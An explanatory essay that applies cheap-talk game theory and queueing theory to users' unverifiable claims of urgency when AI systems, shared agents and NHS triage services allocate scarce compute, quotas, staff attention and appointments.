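# When an AI system's attention is actually scarce among competing users

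## What can be scarce, and when a claim of urgency becomes a problem

People often tell an AI system that a request is important because a deadline is close or a mistake would be expensive. By writing something like "this is urgent, please take extra care", they ask the system to start sooner and do more work. The time or computation for this has to come from somewhere, and whether other users get less depends on where the person typed the request.

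In a private chat with an AI assistant, nobody else is waiting, so calling a request "urgent" has little effect. Asking for "extra care" may lead the model to work longer on its answer, but the user herself is the one who waits. If her subscription comes with a usage allowance, the extra work also uses up more of that allowance.

Her employer may also have an agent that the whole team uses. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes how Claude, the company's AI model, works in a team's channels on the messaging service Slack, where anyone in a channel can hand it a task. Administrators can cap what each channel spends, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026). If the same employee types the same sentence there, the extra work comes out of a budget she shares with her colleagues. They will hardly notice early in the month, but when spending is close to the cap, her careful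 answer may leave too little money to answer someone else.

The same sentence could appear in the online request form of a doctor's surgery. Accurx, which supplies such forms to British general practices, tells patients who need more urgent help to phone instead, and asks the rest to confirm that they have no medical emergency. That leaves a broad middle range of problems, in which wording can make a large difference. Archer, Kessler and colleagues (2026), in *The use of online consultation tools for common mental health conditions*, describe how practice staff read the form, with the aim of replying within one day. If staff move one patient up the list, others move down. According to NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (2026), practices received 9.5 million submissions that month, 6.1 million of them clinical, and three suppliers' figures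 were still incomplete. That is an average of nearly 1,600 for each of the 5,999 practices that received any.

The same person could have the same need in all three places, and only the setting would change how much other people lose when she gets what she asks for.

An *intensity claim* is a user's statement of how urgent, important or strongly felt a request is. Many intensity claims are *cheap talk*, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication." The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

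Cheap talk can still affect outcomes. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, use a looser definition, under which talk is cheap if it does not directly affect anyone's payoff. They point out that people respond to talk, and that these responses affect payoffs a great deal. For example, a patient loses nothing by typing "urgent", but the appointment she gets because of it may be worth a lot to her and to whoever would have had it otherwise.

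A resource is *scarce among users* when giving more of it to one user leaves less for another or makes them wait longer. An expensive resource is not necessarily scarce in this sense, since a long computation can cost the company that runs it a lot of money without taking anything from other users. Scarcity also varies with demand, just as an extra car delays other drivers at rush hour but not on an empty road.

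### Four things that can run short

Computing capacity is the most obvious thing that can be scarce. A provider's chips serve many users at once, and as long as some chips are idle, extra *effort* on one request (the computation, time or staff attention that goes into it) makes no noticeable difference to the others. Near the limit, extra effort does affect other requests, by an amount that queueing theory can estimate. Users mostly experience this scarcity indirectly, as limits on how much they can use. An *individual quota* belongs to one user, while a *pooled quota* is shared by several. Claude Tag has both. Anthropic bills work in a channel to the organisation, with hard limits for the whole organisation and for each channel, and bills direct messages to the user's own account. An employee who asks for extra care in a channel therefore draws on an allowance she shares with her colleagues,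 which she could avoid by sending the same request as a direct message. Buying more capacity or raising the cap eases this kind of shortage.

The agent's own working time is not scarce in the way a human assistant's is. According to the documentation, two threads in the same channel run as separate sessions, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), so a second task need not wait for the first to finish. This is true even though Anthropic's announcement describes "one Claude that interacts with everyone" in a channel, which suggests a single worker.

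People in the same thread, though, do share the agent. Any of them can redirect a task that a colleague started, and the agent folds the new instruction into the work in progress. Context, the text that a model can take into account at one time, is also finite. When someone brings Claude into the middle of an existing thread, it receives up to 50 messages, counted from the start of the thread, so the most recent ones can be left out. A few talkative colleagues early in the thread can use up the space that a later one needed. Anthropic advises users to restate anything critical.

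Many AI systems have human staff behind them, and running more copies of the software does not give those people more hours. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and then uses together, and that can pick up requests in Slack as they come in. A team can require such an agent to ask permission before it sends an email or adds a calendar event, and a person has to respond each time it asks. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who, once the agents had become fairly independent, coached them to treat human attention as scarce by batching their questions and limiting how many things each person saw at once.

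Health services are in much the same position. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for evaluating AI in triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The systems it describes analyse incoming requests, assess urgency and suggest a route to care, but the final decision remains subject to human review. An AI system can read forms far faster than a receptionist, but it cannot examine the patients.

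Fourth, the decision itself can be scarce. A team meeting happens at one time, and a document has one published version. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built test cases around such conflicts in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one, a chief executive tells the agent to halt the development of new models and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer tells it to continue development and post progress updates on a personal blog. With unlimited computing power the agent could write both texts in a second, but the company would still have to choose between halting development and continuing it.

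Yang and colleagues put the agent's task into a formula. The agent picks one action *a* so as to make the sum

*w*₁*U*₁(*a*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*) + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ(*a*)

as large as it can, within rules about who may overrule whom and who may see what. *U*ᵢ(*a*) stands for how well action *a* serves user *i*, and *w*ᵢ for how much weight that user's interests carry. Every term contains the same *a*, which is where the scarcity lies: the users cannot each have their own. (If one action happens to suit everybody, as when all the participants are free on Tuesday, nothing is in dispute.) In the formula the weights come from outside, set by the organisation or by whoever designs the system. An agent that gives more weight to whoever sounds most insistent lets users set their own weights by talking. The paper raises this worry itself, suggesting that models trained to serve one user have no rule for settling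 conflicts and may favour assertive wording instead.

The distinction between capacity and decisions matters because adding resources helps only with capacity. More chips or a larger staff budget can shorten a queue, and sometimes eliminate it, but neither can give two people the same nine o'clock slot on Monday.

### Five settings

A *one-to-one assistant* is an AI system that works for one user in each conversation, as in the private chat above. Other users affect a conversation only by adding load to the provider's machines.

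A *shared agent* takes requests from several people in the same team or workspace. For example, Anthropic by default lets anyone in a connected Slack workspace call on Claude in a channel, even if they don't have a Claude account.

Rate-limited computing services sell access to models, often to software developers, and cap how much each customer can use in a given period. Some also sell a *priority tier*, in which the provider handles requests sooner, usually for a higher price.

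Public services with queues use AI to sort requests for something that people provide, such as a medical appointment. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* sets out plans for a triage tool in the NHS App to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and every user of the app by April 2028. The tool asks patients about their condition, then either directs them to a service or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care.

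Finally, some agents act on behalf of several people or organisations, called *principals*, whose interests may conflict. An agent shared by a team is in the same position as soon as two teammates want incompatible things from it, so the boundary between the two settings is loose. Still, a team shares a budget and usually a goal, whereas separate principals may share only the agent.

### Five conditions for a problem between users

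An exaggerated claim of urgency can be annoying, or wasteful, in any of these settings. For it to become a cheap-talk problem between users, five conditions have to hold together:

1. Something is scarce among the users.
2. The allocation responds to claims, so that a person who says "urgent" gets more, or gets it sooner.
3. Nobody can check the claims.
4. The claims cost nothing to make.
5. People want more whatever their true need.

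The surgery's request form can meet all five. Archer and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners and 21 patients in and around Bristol in 2023, and they report that some patients exaggerate to be seen sooner and that some choose particular words so that staff will sort them as urgent. The study covers only patients with anxiety or depression, and staff, not AI, read the forms. Interviews on this scale can show that the behaviour exists but give little indication of how common it is. Some patients instead wrote less than they might have because they worried about who would read it. Others may not know how much emphasis the system expects. In *Patients’ Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, a Swedish interview study, one patient wondered how much to write "to be taken seriously".

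Take away any one condition and the problem changes or disappears, though sometimes at a price.

When an AI system's attention isn't scarce, as is usually the case in a private chat, a user who overstates her need wastes her own time and allowance, or the provider's money, but doesn't harm other users. The provider may still have good reasons to discourage needless effort, but they concern its costs rather than fairness among users.

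If the allocation ignores claims, nobody gains by exaggerating, but a person with a real emergency waits along with everyone else. The opposite is an *honour policy*, which gives priority to whoever says they need it, without checking. A spending cap in Claude Tag ignores claims, since the system declines any work that would exceed the limit, however urgent the request. The blocked user can still ask a human administrator for more, and the administrator may well respond to the plea. Farrell and Rabin use "babbling" for the extreme case, in which the listener disregards whatever anyone says, so speakers have no reason to say anything informative and the listener has no reason to start paying attention. They show that this outcome is always consistent with rational behaviour, but consider it absurd where the two sides have no reason to mislead each other.

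Checking a claim of urgency provides evidence of whether it is true. A doctor who phones the patient back soon learns more than the form contained, and a shared calendar shows whether the client presentation is this afternoon. But somebody has to do the checking, and in a doctor's surgery that uses staff time, which is already scarce.

Another way to sort claims of urgency is to charge for priority. People who would gain little from it then tend not to ask, so willingness to pay is evidence of need that a claim alone can't provide. Economists call this costly signalling. A charge also sorts people by what they can afford, which is a serious objection in a health service and a milder one among companies buying computing time. The risk of losing credibility can also discourage exaggeration. In a Slack channel, the whole team can see who asked for what, and colleagues may stop believing someone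 who marks everything as urgent. A patient filling in a form doesn't face that risk, because there is no group of peers watching the requests.

The last condition is about what people want, and Farrell and Rabin illustrate it with a job candidate. An employer has two posts, one that demands high ability and one that suits low ability, and does not know the candidate's ability. If she would enjoy the demanding post only when she is up to it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can ask her. But if the demanding post pays better and she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer will learn nothing from her answer.

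A patient who needs a repeat prescription is often like the first candidate. A same-day appointment would only make her miss a morning of work, so she truthfully says there is no hurry. A patient who has waited three weeks with a painful knee may be closer to the second. Many people fall between the two, wanting somewhat more than they need but less than they could get. The theory of cheap talk shows that their claims can still carry some information, in rough categories.

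## Theory: when unverifiable claims carry information

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how rough these categories have to be. In their model, a sender knows something that a listener does not, and sends a message about it. The message affects them only through the action the listener then takes. When users request help, the sender is a user who knows how urgent her need is, and the listener is the AI system or staff member deciding her priority.

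Most applications use a simple version that Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, call "uniform quadratic". The user's true urgency is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses a level of priority *a* and has a loss of (*a* − *t*)², so the listener's best choice is *a* = *t*. The user would prefer *t* + *b*, where *b* is her *bias*, so her loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². If *b* is 0.05, for example, she wants a priority one-twentieth of the scale higher than a fully informed listener would give her. Both sides know *b*, but only the user knows *t*.

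Suppose users stated their exact urgency and the listener believed them. A user at 0.40 who wanted the priority given to 0.45 would say 0.45. If the listener learned to subtract 0.05, she would say 0.50, and so on. Farrell and Rabin point out that this argument rules out only precise talk. When the listener responds to just a few different messages, the next one up may bring far more priority than the user wants, and then she has no reason to exaggerate.

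### How many grades the bias allows

Users might choose among a few words, such as "low", "medium" and "high", each covering a range of urgency. The listener learns only the range from a word, and does best by setting the priority at its midpoint. For users to choose their words honestly, a user exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two words, or users just to one side of her would switch. She is indifferent when her preferred priority, *t* + *b*, is halfway between the two midpoints.

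If the range below her has width *L* and the range above has width *R*, the midpoints are *t* − *L*/2 and *t* + *R*/2. The point halfway between them is *t* + (*R* − *L*)/4. Setting this equal to *t* + *b* gives

*R* − *L* = 4*b*.

So each range is wider than the one below it by four times the bias. If there are *N* ranges and the lowest has width *w*, the widths are *w*, *w* + 4*b*, *w* + 8*b* and so on. They have to add up to 1, which means that

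*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* must be greater than zero, *N* grades are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

When *b* is 0, this sets no limit, and users can be completely honest. When *b* is 1/20, three grades give 0.6, which is small enough, but four give 1.2, which is too large. When *b* is 1/4, even two grades give exactly 1, which is also too large, so the listener learns nothing. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) lists the exact ranges for four values of *b*, and the same formula gives the other rows below.

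| Bias *b* | Most grades possible | Share of users in the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | – |
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 49% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 65% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 74% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% |

Even a bias of 1/20 leads more than half of all users to claim the top grade, "high", so the listener can't distinguish someone in the middle of the scale from someone at the top. This is a problem for a service that sorts people by urgency, because it most needs fine distinctions among its most urgent cases.

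Three grades cut the listener's average loss by about four fifths, from 0.083 when messages carry no information to 0.016. The remaining vagueness hurts users too. The listener allows for exaggeration, so it gets users no more priority on average, but it leads the listener to misjudge individual cases. A user's average loss is 0.018 with three grades, compared with 0.0025 if everyone were honest and the listener acted on the exact truth. Users would therefore gain if they could all commit to honesty beforehand, but cheap talk by definition involves no such commitment.

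The formula gives the maximum number of grades. Any smaller number is also an *equilibrium*, and so is babbling. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour alone. Crawford and Sobel favour the finest grading, partly because both sides expect to do best under it before the user learns her own need. Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that graded equilibria exist, but they repaired it and confirmed the theorem.

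### What the bias could stand for

Crawford and Sobel take the bias as given. When users compete for something scarce, *b* can be interpreted as a measure of the loss to others that a user ignores. This interpretation is not in their paper, but it fits the simple version exactly. Suppose each unit of priority one user receives causes the others a total loss of 2*b*. The user considers only her own loss, (*a* − *t* − *b*)². A listener who cares about everyone adds 2*ba* for the others, which gives (*a* − *t*)² plus terms that do not depend on *a*. This listener's best choice is therefore *a* = *t*, as in the original model.

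On an idle system, giving one user extra priority doesn't harm the others, so *b* is 0 and she can be honest. As the system gets busier, the harm to others grows and the number of possible grades falls. If the interpretation is right, statements of urgency become less informative as the service depends on them more.

Sharing the burden reduces a user's bias only a little. If a team of five splits it equally, she bears a fifth herself, so her bias is a fifth smaller than if strangers bore all of it. Caring about her colleagues could reduce her bias much further. The interpretation also assumes that everyone has the same bias and that each extra unit of priority places the same burden on the others, and neither assumption is likely to be exactly true.

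### One early slot

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a user with a modest need wants only modest priority, so a large exaggeration doesn't appeal to her. But when there is only one item to allocate, a user with a modest need often wants more than modest priority.

Suppose two people want the same early appointment. It is worth 10 to the one whose need is urgent and 2 to the one whose need is routine, and a later appointment is worth 0 to both. An AI agent books the appointment without knowing whose need is urgent. It follows an honour policy and tosses a coin if both people claim urgency or neither does.

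If the urgent user claims urgency and the routine user is honest, the routine user gets nothing. If she also claims urgency, she has an even chance of getting the slot, which is worth 2 to her, so she gains 1 on average. If the other user makes no claim, lying raises her chance from one half to certainty, which is again an average gain of 1. She therefore gains by lying whatever the other user does. The urgent user gains 5 by claiming urgency in either case, so both claim it and the agent tosses a coin. The average total value is (10 + 2)/2 = 6, the same as in a lottery that ignores claims, whereas giving the slot to the urgent user would have produced 10.

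Adding stronger words such as "critical" or "emergency" doesn't help, because both users would choose whichever word gave the best chance of the slot. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes titled *Cheap Talk*, gives the general condition: talk can be informative only if senders with different information want different things from the listener. Here both want the early slot. (A charge of 3 for claiming urgency would deter only the routine user, but then the talk would no longer be cheap.)

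Suppose someone alone with an AI assistant can have a quick answer or wait ten minutes for a deeper one. The deeper answer is worth an extra 10 to her if the question is important and an extra 2 if it is not, and waiting reduces her payoff by 5 in either case. Saying that the question is important gets her the deeper answer, which leaves her 5 better off if it really is important and 3 worse off if it is not. She therefore does best by telling the truth, and the assistant can believe her.

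Farrell and Rabin call this "self-signaling", meaning that she wants the listener to believe her question is important if and only if it is. The values of 10 and 2 are the same as in the appointment example, but this time she is the one who has to wait. If the wait reduced her payoff by only 1, perhaps because she was going to lunch anyway, she would want the deeper answer whether or not her question was important. But an assistant that considered only her interests would give it to her without being told the question was important, so she would still have no need to lie.

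### People who ask to cut in line

The routine user who lies about the appointment may have an urgent need of her own next month, so if the same people keep meeting, each can gain from a custom of letting urgent requests through. *Cutting in Line* (Allon and Hanany, 2012) studies when such a custom can survive in a queue that nobody manages. One of its examples is a paediatrician in Haifa whose door had a sign asking people to let more urgent cases go first.

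In their model, each person who arrives can join the end of the line or ask to go ahead, perhaps giving an excuse. If she asks, she starts with the last person in line and works forward until somebody refuses. Some requests are urgent and others are routine. The people in line can't tell which is which at the time, but they can find out afterwards. For example, they may later see a traveller who said her flight was about to leave sitting in the airport restaurant. Her claim was therefore not cheap talk in the strict sense, because others could eventually check it.

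When people meet only once, checking claims afterwards is useless because there is no later chance to punish a lie. Allon and Hanany prove that everyone then refuses every request to cut in. People who let someone through wait longer and get nothing in return, so the queue runs in order of arrival, and even honest people with urgent needs have to wait. An AI agent that manages a queue is not waiting in it, so it could accept such requests without losing anything. But strangers who knew this would all claim urgency, as in the appointment example.

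When people meet repeatedly, they can follow a custom under which those with urgent requests go ahead of those with routine ones. If anyone turns out to have lied, everybody refuses all requests from then on. A person with a routine request then has to weigh a shorter wait today against losing the custom for good. If all requests take equally long to serve and everyone learns of every lie, honesty survives when

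*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ [*c*ₗ/(*c*ₕ − *c*ₗ)] × 1/[*α*(1 − *α*)].

Here *δ*, between 0 and 1, is how much a person's next visit matters to her compared with this one. Each minute of waiting makes her worse off by *c*ₕ if her request is urgent and by *c*ₗ if it is routine, and *α* is the share of requests that are urgent.

If waiting costs 10 for an urgent request and 2 for a routine one, and half of all requests are urgent, the right-hand side equals 1, so the next visit has to matter at least half as much as the present one. That fraction rises to nearly three quarters if only one request in ten is urgent, because people seldom need to go ahead of others. It is also nearly three quarters if nine in ten are urgent, because going ahead of the few routine requests saves little time. If half of all requests are urgent but an urgent wait costs 3 instead of 10, the next visit has to matter almost nine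 tenths as much.

This condition does not depend on how busy the queue is. A longer queue makes lying more tempting, but it makes the custom more valuable in the same proportion. This result is more hopeful than the one for the bias, where a busier system made talk less informative. The results differ because people here expect to meet again.

The condition is harder to meet when few people notice a lie. Allon and Hanany also consider a queue in which only the person directly behind the liar finds out. On later visits, that person starts cutting in and refusing requests, people who notice this do the same, and the custom gradually breaks down. An event that everyone sees can restore it. People now need to be patient, but not too patient, because those who care a great deal about the future would rather overlook a lie than help to destroy the custom. Allon and Hanany give a numerical example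 with ten customers, where waiting costs 10 for an urgent request and 0.2 for a routine one. Of the eleven levels of patience they tried between 0.1 and 0.99, honesty survived only at 0.6. When they halved the cost of an urgent wait, it survived at 0.8 and 0.9.

A team's channel is close to the favourable case because the same colleagues ask every week and can see one another's requests. Patients can't see each other's requests, but the surgery's staff see them afterwards and could in principle remember who had exaggerated. Allon and Hanany note that, where everyone learns of a lie, the custom can survive just as well if people punish only the liar. Punishing patients this way would be risky in a health service, because someone who exaggerated last time may be seriously ill today.

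Repeated meetings can also support customs that have little to do with need. *Essays on Strategic Queueing* (Alves, 2016) extended the model to regulars and occasional visitors who all mind waiting equally. If the regulars care enough about future visits, they can keep up a custom of letting one another cut in ahead of the occasional visitors. Heavy users of a team's agent might similarly come to honour each other's claims over those of a colleague who rarely uses it.

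### How far the assumptions hold

All these results assume that people are self-interested and lie whenever it benefits them. Strangers in real queues are often kinder. Allon and Hanany describe a field experiment by Oberholzer-Gee, who offered people money to let a stranger cut in. Most agreed to wait longer, and only a small minority took the money. This is hard to reconcile with the prediction that people who meet only once refuse every request.

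Many people also dislike lying, as Chung and Harbaugh found for most participants in a laboratory experiment. Even a little reluctance to lie matters in theory. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews several versions of the model that allow for it. In Chen's version, a few senders always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe what they hear. Under some further restrictions, only one equilibrium remains, and it approaches the finest grading that Crawford and Sobel found as these honest and trusting people become rarer.

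In another version, speakers lose something by lying or some listeners are credulous, and the scale has no upper limit. Everyone can then exaggerate and the listener can still work out the truth, much as a teacher can rank pupils whose marks are all too generous. A form whose top box is "very urgent" leaves less room for this, because people who have ticked that box can't exaggerate further.

The sender may also be a language model that writes requests for a user. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight models as senders, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and told them the true state, the bias and how the payoffs worked. The models' messages carried 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the finest equilibrium allows. The models usually stated the true number plus their bias rather than a rough grade, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it.

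At least one model, GPT-5.5, could give the strategic answer. When told how many grades the equilibrium had, it named a correct range in 65 to 80 percent of its messages. But the listener was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, and adopting the grades usually increased the sender's loss. The experiment therefore gives little indication of what models would do when vagueness benefits them.

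The theory also assumes that the listener knows how much people exaggerate, but a real listener may be unsure. Blume, Board and Kawamura describe a version of the model, by Morgan and Stocken, in which the listener doesn't know the sender's bias. Unbiased senders can then reveal the exact truth when the state is low enough. In a queue, where the state is how urgent a request is, this would mean that the listener can believe someone who says "there's no hurry" even when they can't believe someone who says "this is urgent". That makes sense because few people would understate their need.

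An AI listener may fail to use even the information it has. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested five language models on job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings, where the listener could check some claims at a cost and had to judge the rest. Both sides knew the rules and each other's aims. Models that were good at persuading were often poor at judging, and listeners became harder to mislead once the researchers gave them a written summary of successful play from earlier rounds. An agent that sorts requests might also need experience of how its own users exaggerate.

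The listener in Crawford and Sobel's model decides what to do only after hearing the message, whereas a software operator can fix a rule in advance and keep to it. According to Blume, Board and Kawamura, Goltsman and colleagues showed that a listener who can commit to letting an arbitrator decide does strictly better than one who keeps the decision. A simple example is a rule that gives every user the priority she asks for, up to a cap of 0.95. With a bias of 1/20, nine users in ten get exactly what they want. The rule is *incentive compatible*, meaning telling the truth is each user's best choice, because she gains nothing by asking for more than she wants. The listener's average loss is about 0.002, compared with 0.016 under three grades.

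The rule works only if users trust the operator to keep to it, because an operator who hears 0.45 can infer that the true urgency is 0.40 and would then prefer to give 0.40. The operator must also be able to give people different amounts of priority without the harm to others rising as everyone asks for a little more, which is doubtful in a crowded queue. The rule fails completely when there is a single early appointment, since both users ask for the whole of it.

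## Theory: how much one user's extra effort costs the rest

The bias *b* can stand for the harm to other people that a user ignores when she asks for more. We can calculate that harm with queueing theory. In the simplest queue, one server handles requests in the order they arrive. Requests arrive at random, at a steady average rate, and the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution, so most are fairly short and a few are very long. The load, ρ, is the share of time the server is busy.

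Suppose the server spends one extra second on one user. Everyone behind her waits one second longer, and so does everyone who arrives before the server next runs out of work. The *delay cost to others*, meaning the extra waiting that serving one request imposes on everyone else, is therefore one second for each of these people.

To count them, start with the people who are waiting when the server finishes with her. In this kind of queue there are ρ/(1 − ρ) of them on average. While the server deals with any one of them, another ρ people arrive on average, then ρ² while it deals with those, and so on. Each person waiting therefore adds 1 + ρ + ρ² + … = 1/(1 − ρ) people to the chain, including herself. Multiplying the two numbers gives a delay to others of

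ρ/(1 − ρ)²

seconds for each extra second of effort. Haviv and Ritov published an exact formula for first-come queues in 1998, which Jacobovic and Mandjes (2022), in *Externalities in queues as stochastic processes*, generalise. It gives the same answer for a request of average length.

| Load | People waiting when she finishes | Delay to others from one extra second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.12 seconds |
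| 50% | 1 | 2 seconds |
| 80% | 4 | 20 seconds |
| 90% | 9 | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 19 | 380 seconds |

The user also waits the extra second that her request takes. Below a load of about 38%, she loses more time than all the other users combined, so her own impatience is a reasonable check on what she asks for. At 90% load, she bears about 1/91 of the total time lost.

How much extra effort for one user delays the others therefore depends on the load, not on the kind of product. A one-to-one assistant can cause long delays if its servers are nearly full, while a shared agent that is idle most of the day causes almost none.

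At 90% load, ninety people each lose one second, too little for any of them to notice. The harm becomes noticeable when everybody asks for more. If every request gets 5% more effort, the load rises from 90% to 94.5%, and the average time from arrival to answer nearly doubles. At 50% load, the same change increases that average by only about a tenth.

The figures in the table are averages, and a server that tracks its queue length can do better than rely on them. If *k* people are waiting when the server finishes with a user, spending one more second on her adds about *k*/(1 − ρ) seconds to the others' combined wait. At 90% load, this is close to zero when nobody is waiting and 200 seconds when twenty people are. A service could therefore spend extra time on a user when few people are waiting, even on a busy day.

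An extra second of work delays other users more when the request is already long. At 50% load, it adds 11 seconds to their combined wait if the request is ten times the average length, compared with 2 seconds for a request of average length, because more people are waiting behind the longer one. Jacobovic and Mandjes prove that the delay from a further second never falls as a request gets longer, whatever the pattern of arrivals. Requests for extra care often concern work that is already long, so they tend to delay others more.

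### When many requests share a chip

A language model can work on many requests at once, unlike the server in this queue or a single doctor reading forms. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, from memory. Reading them takes most of the time, but the chip can then use them for many requests at once. Providers therefore process requests in batches, and a new request can join a batch while the others are still running.

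McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, express the time a request takes as

*L* = *ax*² + *bx* + *c* + *y*(*d* + *eB* + *fBx*).

Here *x* is the number of tokens in the prompt, *y* the number in the answer and *B* the number of requests in the batch. The first three terms are the time to process the prompt, which does not depend on the batch. The bracket is the time per token of the answer, and it grows slightly with each request in the batch. The other letters are constants for a particular model and type of chip.

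For Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on a cluster of eight Nvidia H100 chips, *d* is 11.9 milliseconds. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each request in the batch adds only 0.057 milliseconds to that. A token takes 12.0 milliseconds when one request runs alone and 15.5 when 64 run together. Each user's answer therefore arrives about 30% more slowly, but the cluster produces roughly 49 times as much text. (The paper describes the underlying times as measured in one place and simulated in another, so the exact values deserve some caution.)

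Suppose one of the 64 users asks for extra care, and the model writes 1,000 more tokens as a result. She waits 15.5 seconds longer. If the batch stays full, the other 63 places lose a total of 3.6 seconds, or less than a tenth of a second each. Each extra second for her therefore delays the others by about 0.23 seconds in total, compared with 0.03 seconds in a batch of eight.

These figures are far below those in the table for a busy single server, but the formula covers only requests already running. McDougall and Sankaralingam leave out queues and capacity limits, so the calculation doesn't count anyone waiting for the user's place in the batch.

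Measurements on other hardware show the same trade-off, and it is sometimes harsher. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested three models on Nvidia's older A100 chips. As batches grew, the delay per token kept rising while the gain in total output levelled off. They call the region beyond that point a "latency trap". *Understanding the Performance and Power of LLM Inferencing on Edge Accelerators* (2025) reports results from a small device meant to run models outside a data centre. Increasing the batch from 32 requests to 128 raised the time to finish it from 10 seconds to 22 and tripled total output, from 184 to 558 tokens per second.

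### When memory runs out

Memory usually limits how large a batch can get. While a model works on a request, it stores intermediate results for every token so far in a key-value cache and keeps them until the answer is finished. For Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, the cache for 10,000 tokens takes up about 2.4 gigabytes, according to *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026).

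Extra effort takes up memory as well as time. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured a cache on one H100 that had room for 245,088 tokens, enough for 119 requests of 2,048 tokens each but only 7 of 32,768. A user whose request makes the model reason at length may therefore take up as much of the cache as sixteen users with 2,048-token requests, and for longer.

*Priming* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used program for running models, schedules requests. It admits requests until the cache is full, then makes new ones wait until another finishes. If answers run longer than expected, it interrupts some running requests, puts them back in the queue and later repeats much of the work on their prompts. In one test in *Does Execution Require Target KV Fidelity?* (2026), a standard setup with a 20-gigabyte cache and up to 36 requests at once interrupted requests 4,989 times.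 *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* reports that existing systems can leave a large fraction of requests stalled for minutes.

The change from a slight slowdown to a long wait can be abrupt. In a load test on an A100, *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) found that the median user waited 91 milliseconds for the first token with 200 simultaneous users, about 12 seconds with 500, and 18.5 seconds with 1,000. The test included no loads between 200 and 500 users, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. Memory pressure is a plausible cause, but the test did not measure it.

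Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, combine both stages in one model. Until the batch is full, each added request lengthens every step by a fixed amount. Once it is full (at 256 requests by default in vLLM), new arrivals wait, and the predicted wait grows without limit as the load approaches 100%. Across 224 test conditions with two language models on an H100, the predicted time between tokens was off by 5% to 8% on average. The researchers left out the runs closest to saturation, so the evidence is weakest at the loads where one user's extra effort delays others most. They also assume random arrivals, but a 213-day record of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service showed more uneven traffic, which makes queues longer at the same average load.

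Even when a batch of 256 is full, the single-server figures overstate the harm. An extra second in one place directly delays only the next request to take that place, while the other 255 places keep becoming free. About one in 256 of the people waiting is affected, and at 90% load a large system has a queue much less often than a single server does. The 90-second figure fits better where the scarce resource is one person, such as a manager who has to approve everything before an agent sends it.

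A provider can also keep the load down by adding machines. Ramani and Tantawi built a controller that does this automatically. It missed its speed targets in only 7 of 127 checks while traffic rose fourfold. When spare machines run out, or the provider would rather not pay for them, some users have to wait, and the provider needs a rule for choosing which ones.

### Who should go first

Changing the order of a queue can't remove the waiting. Kleinrock proved a conservation law to this effect in 1965. Elmachtoub, Kanoria and Tan (2026), in *Joint Service Depth and Priority Design in Queueing Systems*, use a version for two groups of users and a server that can interrupt one request to start another:

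ρ₁*w*₁ + ρ₂*w*₂ = (ρ₁*x*₁ + ρ₂*x*₂)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂).

Each group has a load ρ, an average service time *x* and an average time *w* from arrival to completion. The right-hand side does not depend on who goes first. The equation holds as long as the server is never idle while someone is waiting.

Suppose that half of all requests are urgent and half are routine, that each needs a minute of processing on average, and that the server is busy 80% of the time. If the server takes requests in order of arrival, both kinds take an average of 5 minutes from arrival to completion. If urgent requests always go first, they average 1.7 minutes and routine ones 8.3, so the time saved on each urgent request, 3.3 minutes, is added to a routine one.

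This exchange is worthwhile if urgent users mind waiting more. Suppose each minute of waiting does 10 units of harm to an urgent user and 2 to a routine user. The average harm per request is then 30 if requests are served in order of arrival and 16.7 if urgent ones go first. But under an honour policy, routine users could claim urgency too. If everyone did, the server would be back to order of arrival, with an average harm of 30. If only the routine users did, perhaps because the urgent users were more scrupulous, the average would rise to 43.3, which is worse than if the server ignored claims.

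When requests differ in length, the best order depends on both length and urgency. Suppose an urgent request takes 20 minutes and a routine one takes 2, and each minute of waiting does 10 units of harm to the urgent user and 2 to the routine user. Serving the urgent request first makes the routine user wait 20 minutes, which does 40 units of harm. Serving the routine request first is better, because the urgent user waits only 2 minutes, which does 20 units.

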